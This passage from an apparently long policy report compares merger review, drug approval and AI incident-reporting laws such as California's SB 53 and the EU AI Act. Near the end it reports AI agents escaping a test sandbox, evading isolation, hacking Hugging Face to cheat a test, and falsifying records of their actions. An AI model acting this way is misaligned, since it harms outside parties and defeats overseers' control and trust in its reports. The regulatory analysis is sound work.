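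Mergers of all sizes became less common after 2001, so simply comparing the number before and after would be misleading. Wollmann therefore compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers, and asked whether the gap between the two had changed more among newly exempt deals than among larger ones. This comparison implied about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year. The result held up when Wollmann left out the largest deals, and again when he left out the software industry.

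Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but points out that the study can't show whether they did any harm. Wollmann treated companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes often cover far more than a single market. In 52 of 80 price-fixing cases from the 1970s, the coded industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the affected market. Some of the extra mergers may also have been harmless deals that companies had previously avoided because of filing costs.

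Wollmann's later study of American dialysis clinics gives stronger evidence of harm. Patients need treatment several times a week, so they use clinics nearby, and two clinics worth a few million dollars each can make up a whole local market. Between 1996 and 2017, about 4,000 clinics changed hands, and only around half of these purchases were reportable. When a reportable purchase would have left a local market highly concentrated, the FTC forced the sale of clinics to prevent this in almost 90 percent of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even those that created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86 percent. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger would have brought about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The estimate leaves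 out companies' filing costs, which would have to be enormous to reverse the result.

Studies of other parts of health care differ on how much notification matters. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) finds that acquisitions of patented drugs raised net prices by 60 percent on average when the deals fell below the disclosure threshold. Other deals had a small, statistically insignificant effect. Brand and colleagues studied 558 hospital mergers and found an average price rise of about 5 percent, but no evidence that prices rose more when companies hadn't notified the government. They suggest that insurers or others may have told the agencies about worrying mergers anyway. This is plausible because insurers negotiate hospital prices and lose money when those prices rise. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sets most dialysis prices, so private insurers had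 less reason to report dialysis mergers.

This suggests that compulsory notice is most valuable when outsiders are unlikely to report a problem themselves. For AI, this is a stronger reason to require notice of internal deployment, which outsiders rarely see, than of public release.

### Deals just below the threshold

Companies can also adjust a deal to fit the rules. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) studied purchases of companies with drugs in development. A buyer that already sells a similar drug may want to shut down the new one before it becomes a competitor. Using data on more than 16,000 drug projects, they estimate that 5.3 to 7.4 percent of acquisitions had this purpose.

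They then looked at deals priced within 5 percent of the notification threshold. For many drug deals the effective threshold was $200 million, adjusted each year, because the companies being bought had too few assets or sales for a smaller deal to be reportable. Deals clustered just below the threshold when the buyer had a competing drug or project, but not otherwise. Companies eventually launched 1.8 percent of the drugs acquired just below the threshold and 9.1 percent of those acquired just above it. They discontinued 94.6 percent and 83.3 percent, respectively.

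Clustering alone would be weak evidence of avoidance, because companies like round numbers; Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million. But only buyers with competing drugs clustered below the threshold, which a preference for round numbers can't explain. Cunningham and colleagues also repeated the comparison around an invented threshold of $150 million and found no similar difference in what happened to the drugs. Their evidence suggests that some buyers deliberately kept harmful deals small enough to avoid review, although the Act forbids manipulating a deal's value for this purpose. AI developers may have similar opportunities to stay below a compute threshold.

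### Voluntary notice in Britain, compulsory notice in Australia

Britain's general merger law has never required notification, so companies may complete a deal without telling the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA follows the news and can investigate on its own initiative. It generally has four months from when a completed deal becomes public to begin an in-depth investigation. It can order the companies to run their businesses separately in the meantime, and can force a sale if it finds that the merger harms competition. Companies that expect the CMA to object therefore have a reason to consult it before completing a deal.

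In 2020, Meta bought Giphy, a library of animated images, without waiting for approval from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA ordered it to sell, and in 2023 Meta sold Giphy for $53 million, a small fraction of what it had paid. The risk of such a loss encourages companies to notify the CMA voluntarily, but only if the CMA can separate the businesses again. A similar system for AI might therefore suit hosted models but not open weights, because released copies cannot be recalled.

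Australia also relied on voluntary notice until the end of 2025. Since 1 January 2026, companies have had to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of deals above set thresholds, according to the ACCC's *About mergers and acquisitions registers*. They may not complete these deals until they have clearance, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New merger regime first quarter insights*. The ACCC can itself prohibit a deal, subject to review by a tribunal, whereas the American agencies must persuade a court to block one, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026). Both features bring Australia closer to prior approval than the United States.

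In the first six months of Australia's new merger regime, the ACCC received nearly 450 notifications and waiver applications, compared with about 330 notifications a year under the old informal system (Sinha, 2026, *Australia's new merger regime saw 450 filings in first six months*). These totals don't show how many risky deals the ACCC had previously missed, because many of the new filings concern deals that nobody thinks are dangerous. Waivers, which excuse companies from full notification, made up about 60 percent of applications by May. Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Australia's new merger control regime*, take this as a sign that the thresholds catch too many harmless deals. But a waiver takes only 13 business days on average, compared with six to ten weeks for an ordinary first-stage review.

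By the end of June the ACCC had approved 115 deals at the first stage and sent only six to a second, according to Australian Competition Law's *ACCC publishes FY25/26 data on the new merger control regime*. It is too early to say whether the new law has prevented any harmful mergers.

Australian law also automatically voids deals that companies should have notified but didn't, although MinterEllison's *Six months in* notes that reforms now before Parliament would change this rule.

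### From mergers to models

The most useful feature of merger control to copy is a short wait for everyone and a longer one for the few cases that look worrying. In the break-even calculation, a 12-week review of every AI model was worthwhile only if a dangerous model would otherwise do at least about $62 billion of harm. Suppose instead that every developer waits one week, and the agency selects one model in ten for another 11 weeks. The average cost of waiting falls from $600 million to $105 million per model. If the agency selects every dangerous model that the full review would have caught, the break-even point falls to about $12 billion. If it selects only half of them, the break-even point is about $25 billion.

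Regulators would probably find it harder to choose the right models to examine closely than the right mergers. Merging companies write contracts, board papers and sales forecasts for their own purposes, and an agency can demand them. Economists have also tested their methods for predicting price rises against hospital mergers that went through. AI developers keep plenty of records too, but regulators have few past disasters they can use to check whether a worrying test result predicts real harm.

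A merger also has a clear completion date, before which the companies must operate separately. In 2025 the FTC sued three oil companies because two of them had taken over much of the third's daily business too early, and they agreed to pay $5.6 million. An AI developer, by contrast, already has its model before release and can use it internally throughout a waiting period, unless the law forbids this. The law would also have to exempt minor updates and define what counts as minor, because if a hosted model changed every week and each change required a 30-day wait, four or five versions would be waiting at any time.

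The biggest difference is how quickly harm builds up. Brand and colleagues found that hospital mergers took four or five years to have their full effect on prices. An agency that misses a harmful merger may therefore still prevent much of the damage by suing later, even if it can't restore the original companies. A model that helps criminals attack computer networks could do most of its harm in weeks.

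Penalties would also need to be larger. American companies that ignore the waiting period risk fines of up to $53,088 a day, or about $370,000 a week. In the break-even calculation, the benefit of releasing a model was $50 million a week. If the developer kept even a tenth of that, it would earn more than 13 times the maximum fine by releasing early.

Treating an agency's silence as permission, as American merger law does, may be reasonable for hosted models if the agency can still order the developer to switch the model off. It is much riskier for open weights, which nobody can recall after release.

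## Drug approval as permission before sale

Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without any government review. From 1938 to 1962, they could sell one if the reviewing agency did not object, which is also how American merger law works. In 1962, Congress began requiring the agency's approval before sale. Researchers have studied the results of these changes for half a century.

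### Poison on sale in 1937

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a toxic ingredient of antifreeze. The company shipped 633 crates. About a month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory ran the first toxicity test and found the poison. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect what was left. The drug killed 107 people, most of them children, according to *FDA Overview*, a slide presentation on the agency's history.

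The disaster was close to a best case for responding after the fact, because the deaths came quickly, doctors could connect them to one product, and inspectors could seize the bottles. Even so, more than 100 people died from a danger that a simple test would have revealed. A law that only required companies to run such a test might have saved them without prior approval, so the disaster is better evidence for compulsory testing than for prior approval.

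### How a 60-day wait kept out thalidomide

The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the agency 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed applications as an FDA medical officer, recalls in *Autobiographical Reflections* that a company could then legally sell the drug if the agency had no objection or forgot the date. Reviewers got a reminder on the 59th day, but Kelsey understood that the agency had once missed a deadline.

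In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that had been on the European market since about 1957. Kelsey had joined the FDA only a month earlier, and her supervisors gave her the application because they expected it to be easy. She and her two fellow reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in it. Merrell had sent reports from about 30 doctors, many of them closer to testimonials than scientific studies.

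Under the law, the FDA could avoid both approving and rejecting a drug by calling the application incomplete, and the 60 days started again each time the company resubmitted it. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes this as a loophole that a colleague, Barbara Moulton, pointed out to Kelsey. On 10 November 1960, just as the 60 days ran out, Kelsey sent Merrell her first letter calling its application incomplete.

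Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about painful nerve damage in people who had taken thalidomide for long periods. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety, and then for evidence about the drug's effects in pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, nine months might harm a fetus. Merrell had no adequate study and offered to put a warning on the label instead. The two sides were still arguing on 30 November 1961, when Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects. Outside the United States, the drug had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies.

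A 60-day waiting period had lasted nearly 15 months. That was extreme, but reviews were already taking about seven months on average by the end of the 1950s. Silence legally meant permission, but a stubborn reviewer could make a company wait until she was satisfied, so the outcome depended heavily on who the reviewer was. A law that set a waiting period for AI models would need to specify who can declare a notice incomplete, on what grounds and how many times. Otherwise the wait could become prior approval for some developers and a formality for others.

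The delay also helped because evidence kept arriving from Europe. Kelsey says that her objections were largely theoretical and that nobody at the FDA was expecting missing limbs. Merrell was unwilling to do the pregnancy study that might have revealed the problem. American regulators learned of the harm because other countries had allowed the drug. Relying on evidence from abroad would work poorly if every country waited, and it would help little with a hosted AI model that the developer planned to release everywhere on the same day.

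Thalidomide reached American patients without FDA approval. Merrell had supplied it to more than 1,000 doctors, nominally for testing, and told some of them that approval was close and that they needn't worry much about keeping records. The FDA believed only 30 or 40 doctors had the drug. It asked for a full list in April 1962, more than four months after learning that the drug had been withdrawn in Germany. Kelsey reports that the agency eventually connected ten American cases to pills from these trials and at least seven to pills from overseas. She thought the agency had probably missed some cases.

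The waiting period kept thalidomide off pharmacy shelves, but it didn't control what the company did before sale. Reviewing AI models only before public release would similarly leave internal use and use by early customers unreviewed.

### Proof first, sale second

The discovery that so many doctors had thalidomide broke a long deadlock over drug reform, and Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug, and had to prove that it was effective as well as safe. The FDA's review period rose from 60 to 180 days. The amendments also gave the agency more control over trials and required companies to obtain patients' informed consent, according to *Part III* of the agency's official history. From 1963, companies also had to give the FDA safety evidence before first testing a drug on people.

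Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new controls on trials addressed what had gone wrong in the United States much more directly.

Today, a company that has finished its laboratory and animal studies must notify the FDA and wait 30 days before starting human trials. The trials can then begin unless the agency orders a hold. The first phase usually tests safety and dosage on a few dozen people. The second tests for early signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and the third typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. The company then applies for approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* explains that the FDA has traditionally expected at least two well-controlled trials, but its faster routes often allow fewer and shorter ones.

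The manufacturer must keep reporting side effects after the drug goes on sale, and doctors can report them too. The FDA can demand further studies, add warnings or withdraw its approval.

Drug regulation is therefore only partly a system of prior approval. It requires a waiting period before a few volunteers are exposed to the risk, approval before the general public is, and notification afterwards. An AI law could likewise require a short wait before a limited release and a full review before a wide one.

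### The drugs that never arrived

Companies introduced about 42 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier pattern to estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, and blamed the amendments for the shortfall. According to *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, he also found that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug without making ineffective drugs any less common. He estimated that, by keeping useful medicines off the market, they imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

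The number of new drugs clearly fell, but the cause is uncertain. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious whatever Congress did, and chemists might have run out of discoveries as easy as those of the 1950s. Britain had looser rules for most of the 1960s, and its drug research also became less productive, though the decline was smaller than in the United States. This suggests that the amendments explain some but not all of the American decline.

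Peltzman's estimate in dollars is even less reliable. He judged how well drugs worked partly by whether people kept buying them, which assumes that doctors and patients can tell whether a drug works. Often they can't, because many patients would have recovered anyway, and this is the main reason for running controlled trials. The estimate also depends on how many disasters like thalidomide the amendments prevented, and eight years of data is far too little to show how often such rare events happen.

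Even so, Peltzman identified a harm that regulators tend to overlook, the loss to patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed. These patients don't know who they are, so they can't complain to Congress as patients harmed by an approved drug can.

By the 1970s, critics objected less to the FDA's refusals than to how long it took to approve drugs, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). In 1992 Congress, the drug companies and the FDA agreed that companies would pay fees so the agency could hire more reviewers, and that the agency would meet deadlines or risk losing the money. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as reported in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency's goal became to decide 90 percent of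 applications within ten months, or six for the most important drugs.

### Deadlines and rushed decisions

The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues found that an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. Approvals had not clustered this way before 1992.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that 14 percent of drugs approved just before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of others. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce these figures, and one of its officials objected that the agency approved most new drugs at or near the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five serious warnings but said the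 FDA's own records had missed some too. The corrected figures were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful noticeably changes them.

Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study covering a longer period. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 6.9 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons.

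Haste may explain why drugs approved just before a deadline have more safety problems, since reviewers under pressure may cut short their final discussions of the label and how to manage the drug's risks. But difficult drugs also take longer to review, so the drugs still undecided near a deadline may simply be riskier. Downing, Shah and colleagues, in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), found more safety problems after near-deadline approvals but fewer after reviews that took under 200 days, according to Pharmacy Times, a trade magazine. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem, since the FDA can safely approve an easy drug quickly. Carpenter and colleagues compared near-deadline approvals with drugs approved at a similar point in the review before deadlines existed, and the near-deadline approvals still had more safety problems. This makes haste the likelier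 explanation for at least part of the pattern.

Agencies reviewing AI models would probably face similar pressure, because every week of waiting costs developers money. A fixed deadline for all models would help in easy cases but do the most damage in hard ones. Merger control works better because the agency can extend its review of a few worrying deals.

### What trials miss and doctors don't report

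Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. Reviewers can't learn much from these trials about harms that are rare or slow to appear. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one case.

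Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Within ten years of approval, about 31 percent had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a public safety notice. The first such problem typically emerged after 4.2 years, as Fricker reports for the cancer news service ecancer. Problems were more common among drugs with accelerated approval, which relies on earlier and less complete evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* finds that 36 of the 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 later had some safety action, usually an added warning.

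These figures make approval look less reliable than it is. Only three of the 123 safety events that Downing and colleagues counted were withdrawals. In the other cases, the FDA learned something new about a drug but still thought it should stay on the market. Withdrawal is a better sign of a mistaken approval, and it is fairly rare. *How safe are new drugs?* finds that 4.2 percent of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 eventually left the market for safety reasons, and cites a figure of 2.9 percent for the United States. The Canadian rate didn't improve over those 20 years, so it offers no evidence that reviewers got better with practice.

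Reporting after approval is supposed to catch what the trials missed, but doctors report very few of the side effects they see. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with the results of intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94 percent of side effects went unreported. Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often in some settings, but even in studies of specific severe reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85 percent went unreported.

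If a million people took the drug that damages one liver in 10,000, about 100 of them would suffer liver failure. At the overall median reporting rate, the agency would receive about six reports. Six might be enough, because liver failure is unusual and a doctor who sees it in a healthy patient will look for a cause. Reports are much less useful for detecting a drug that makes a common illness slightly more common.

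The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. A large trial published in November 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart, which the trial couldn't rule out because it had no placebo group. The FDA added information about the heart risk to the label in 2002. Another trial later compared Vioxx with a placebo and also found more heart attacks. Merck then withdrew the drug in September 2004, nearly four years after the first strong warning.

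Reports from doctors could do little to show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and few doctors would suspect the drug. The published evidence was also incomplete. In December 2005, editors of the journal that had published the first trial announced that the article had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. They learned this from documents that emerged in lawsuits against Merck.

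Neither approval nor notification caught the danger here, because the trials before sale were too small to reveal it and nobody could recognise a reportable case afterwards. Comparing similar groups of people with and without the drug did reveal it. AI could cause harm in the same way by making fraud or hacking somewhat more common. A victim would have no reason to connect a crime with a particular model, so most of this harm would go unreported even if every developer obeyed a duty to report serious incidents.

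### An FDA for AI?

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called in October 2026 for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes around $1 billion of work and that AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The Trump administration had already rejected the idea in July, when its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said it would not require formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Academics have also debated the comparison, including Carpenter, the political scientist who led the research on deadlines, and Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

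The largest developers could afford $1 billion, but time would be a bigger obstacle. In the break-even calculation, a four-week review was worthwhile if a dangerous model would otherwise do more than about $22 billion of harm. The FDA's normal goal is to finish a review in ten months, or about 43 weeks, so waiting would cost $2.15 billion per model instead of $200 million. Wrongful refusals would still add about $20 million, so the break-even point would rise to about $217 billion. Developers would also have newer models by the time the agency decided.

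Drug approval also depends on the product staying the same. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) contrasts drugs, whose chemical composition is stable, with AI systems, which change over time and behave differently in different settings. The agency could reduce this problem by approving a range of future changes in advance, as the FDA already does for some medical devices that use AI. The same paper argues that regulators can evaluate AI without fully understanding how it works, just as doctors can establish that a drug is effective without knowing its mechanism.

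Deciding what to measure is harder. A drug trial tests whether people with a particular disease do better with the drug than without it, and reviewers weigh that benefit against the side effects. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, with no single benefit to measure. *Certified Safe* suggests that the regulator and the developer write a list of requirements while the model is training, and that the developer then plan experiments to show that the finished model meets each one. This would at least give both sides specific requirements to debate. But the paper counts writing a comprehensive list and designing reliable experiments among the main challenges.

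Another advantage of drug trials is that patients aren't trying to make the medicine hurt them. If 1 percent of a well-chosen sample suffers a side effect, about 1 percent of similar patients probably will too. Some users of an AI model will look for ways to make it do harm, and may succeed with a method that no tester tried. A regulator can therefore learn much less about real-world harm from an AI model's test score than from a drug trial.

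The FDA didn't have a mature science of drug testing in 1938, or even in 1960, when Kelsey was surprised to learn how badly companies ran many of their studies. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about the size of a city phone book. By the time Kelsey recorded her recollections, applications filled 150 or 200 volumes or more. Companies learned to run better trials largely because they couldn't sell drugs without them, and AI developers might improve their tests for the same reason.

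That is plausible, but drug testing took decades to improve. Until AI tests improved, the agency would delay every model for reviews that missed many of the dangerous ones. It could start with a few well-understood requirements and add more as the tests got better. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* predicts that an AI approval scheme would be more flexible than earlier schemes, partly because Congress could let agencies write the detailed rules. What happened to the FTC's merger form shows that courts may allow an agency less freedom than this assumes.

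The FDA now faces some of these problems itself. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, most of them narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could assess, and none that used generative AI. In August it was considering whether to require some generative devices to demonstrate competence in their intended clinical tasks, much as clinicians do, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). Such tests could work well for a device with a stated medical purpose. They would be less useful for a general-purpose model, because its developer is unlikely to have sought approval for its most dangerous uses.

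## AI reporting laws and their first results

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union let AI developers train and release models without FDA-style approval, but require them to report on the models' risks and on some incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026, longer than the other two state laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and California said the incident fell below its law's threshold for reporting.

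### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The Act's text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains four main duties.

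A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of internal use. The state doesn't set standards for how companies do these things, but a company violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

Each release also requires a transparency report, which the developer can publish on the same day. For smaller frontier developers, the report covers little more than basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. Giving outsiders a model mainly for testing doesn't count as a release.

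Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Finally, every frontier developer must tell OES about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. A report to OES needs only the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether it involved internal use.

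Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. It also gives OES no power to stop a training run or a release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the Act closely into line with California's law, according to *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. The Act's requirements take effect in January 2027.

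The main difference is New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* adds that New York requires developers to disclose who owns them, and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state. That limit may help the law survive a claim that it unconstitutionally interferes with interstate trade.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. Before it was signed, the bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if there might be an imminent risk of death or serious harm, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*. The law also requires developers to hire an independent auditor to examine their safety practices. Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction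 requires this. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated their laws, which share definitions and core duties. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting companies write their own safety frameworks. But a duty to report incidents needs a definition of "incident", which is itself a detailed rule that can go out of date.

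### Earlier notice and stronger powers in Europe

The EU learns about some models earlier because its compute-threshold notice can be due before training starts. Companies that sign the code of practice also report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees them. Under the code, the test results in these reports should show what the model can do when testers try to draw out its full abilities.

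The AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Unlike OES, the Commission can respond by seeking a model's withdrawal, under enforcement powers it gained in August 2026.

| | California: incidents | California: internal use | EU: compute threshold | EU: serious incidents |
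|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What triggers the duty | A critical safety incident | The developer's own risk assessments | Meeting 10²⁵ operations, or learning that the model will | A serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Two weeks | "Without undue delay" |
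| Recipient | OES, or a suitable authority in 24-hour cases | OES | European Commission | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records requests, with an anonymised yearly summary | Exempt from public-records requests | Confidential, but the Commission publishes a list of models | Confidential |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
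| Can the agency stop a model? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

### The first year of SB 53

The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and OES doesn't have to start publishing its anonymised yearly summaries until January 2027. No enforcement action appears to have become public either.

Outsiders can read the safety frameworks and release reports. But the legislature acknowledged in the Act's opening findings that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so access to these documents is weak evidence that anyone has learned much because of the law. Making publication compulsory is still useful because a company under commercial pressure can no longer quietly stop.

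The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The paper starts from the dilemma that regulating AI early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government checks their claims.

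The study calls the law a critical first step. It finds that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, better information about serious incidents and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports.

These are mostly recommendations for carrying out the law, so they provide little evidence of how well it has worked. Insiders also helped write the study. Its lead author co-wrote the California report that first proposed this approach, and another author has since joined OES.

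SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and a companion set of proposals for California, both from the Institute for Law & AI, examine this weakness. The statute does not let OES order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report. The summaries on internal use cover only the assessments that a developer chose to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by doing less thorough assessments. Other state agencies have general powers to investigate, but they would first need to know that something had happened.

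### Break-ins that California's law didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of the AI agents in an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. They escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

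LawAI puts the number of agents at roughly 1,200, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents got around barriers meant to keep them apart, and some falsified the records of what they had done. An internal model that OpenAI said it never intended to release was mostly responsible. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which became publicly available on 9 July, during the incident, also took part.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Two more incidents came to light later. In May, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download code, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June, an Australian government health portal had been breached.

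The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it. California said that it didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
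- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The July incident was plainly a loss of control, but there were no reports that it had killed or injured anyone. It also wasn't a catastrophe, which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

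The rule on deception came closest to applying. Agents had falsified records, and OpenAI had set out to test their hacking skills rather than deception, so the exception for tests of deception may not have applied. But the rule also required the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that an attack on one company's servers fell far short of a billion-dollar disaster. Others could reply that hundreds of agents hacking an outside company without permission is about as clear a warning as anyone will get. LawAI thinks no developer can judge this with confidence. A company that is unsure has an obvious reason to decide that it needn't report.

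The incident may also have fallen outside the Act, which covers only incidents that involve a frontier model. Public information doesn't confirm whether the internal model had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Requiring actual harm also delays reports of incidents that do qualify. Suppose an escaped model injures nobody but does $1 billion of damage a week, and the developer knows from the first day. If the duty to report starts only when the damage passes $1 billion, the 15 days begin after a week. OES may not hear until day 22, when the damage has reached about $3.1 billion. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, the report would be due on day 10, after about $1.4 billion of damage. If the escape itself were reportable, a 72-hour deadline would make the report due on day 3, after about $0.4 billion of damage.

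Shorter deadlines don't help if the law doesn't cover the event. New York and Illinois share most of California's definitions, so their laws may leave out the same events.

### Why Europe received a report

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office. LawAI shows that it was doubtful whether European law required this, so the report is not clear evidence that the law succeeded.

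The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for AI systems, which are models set up for particular uses. Legislators wrote its definition of a serious incident for systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fitted the break-in, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

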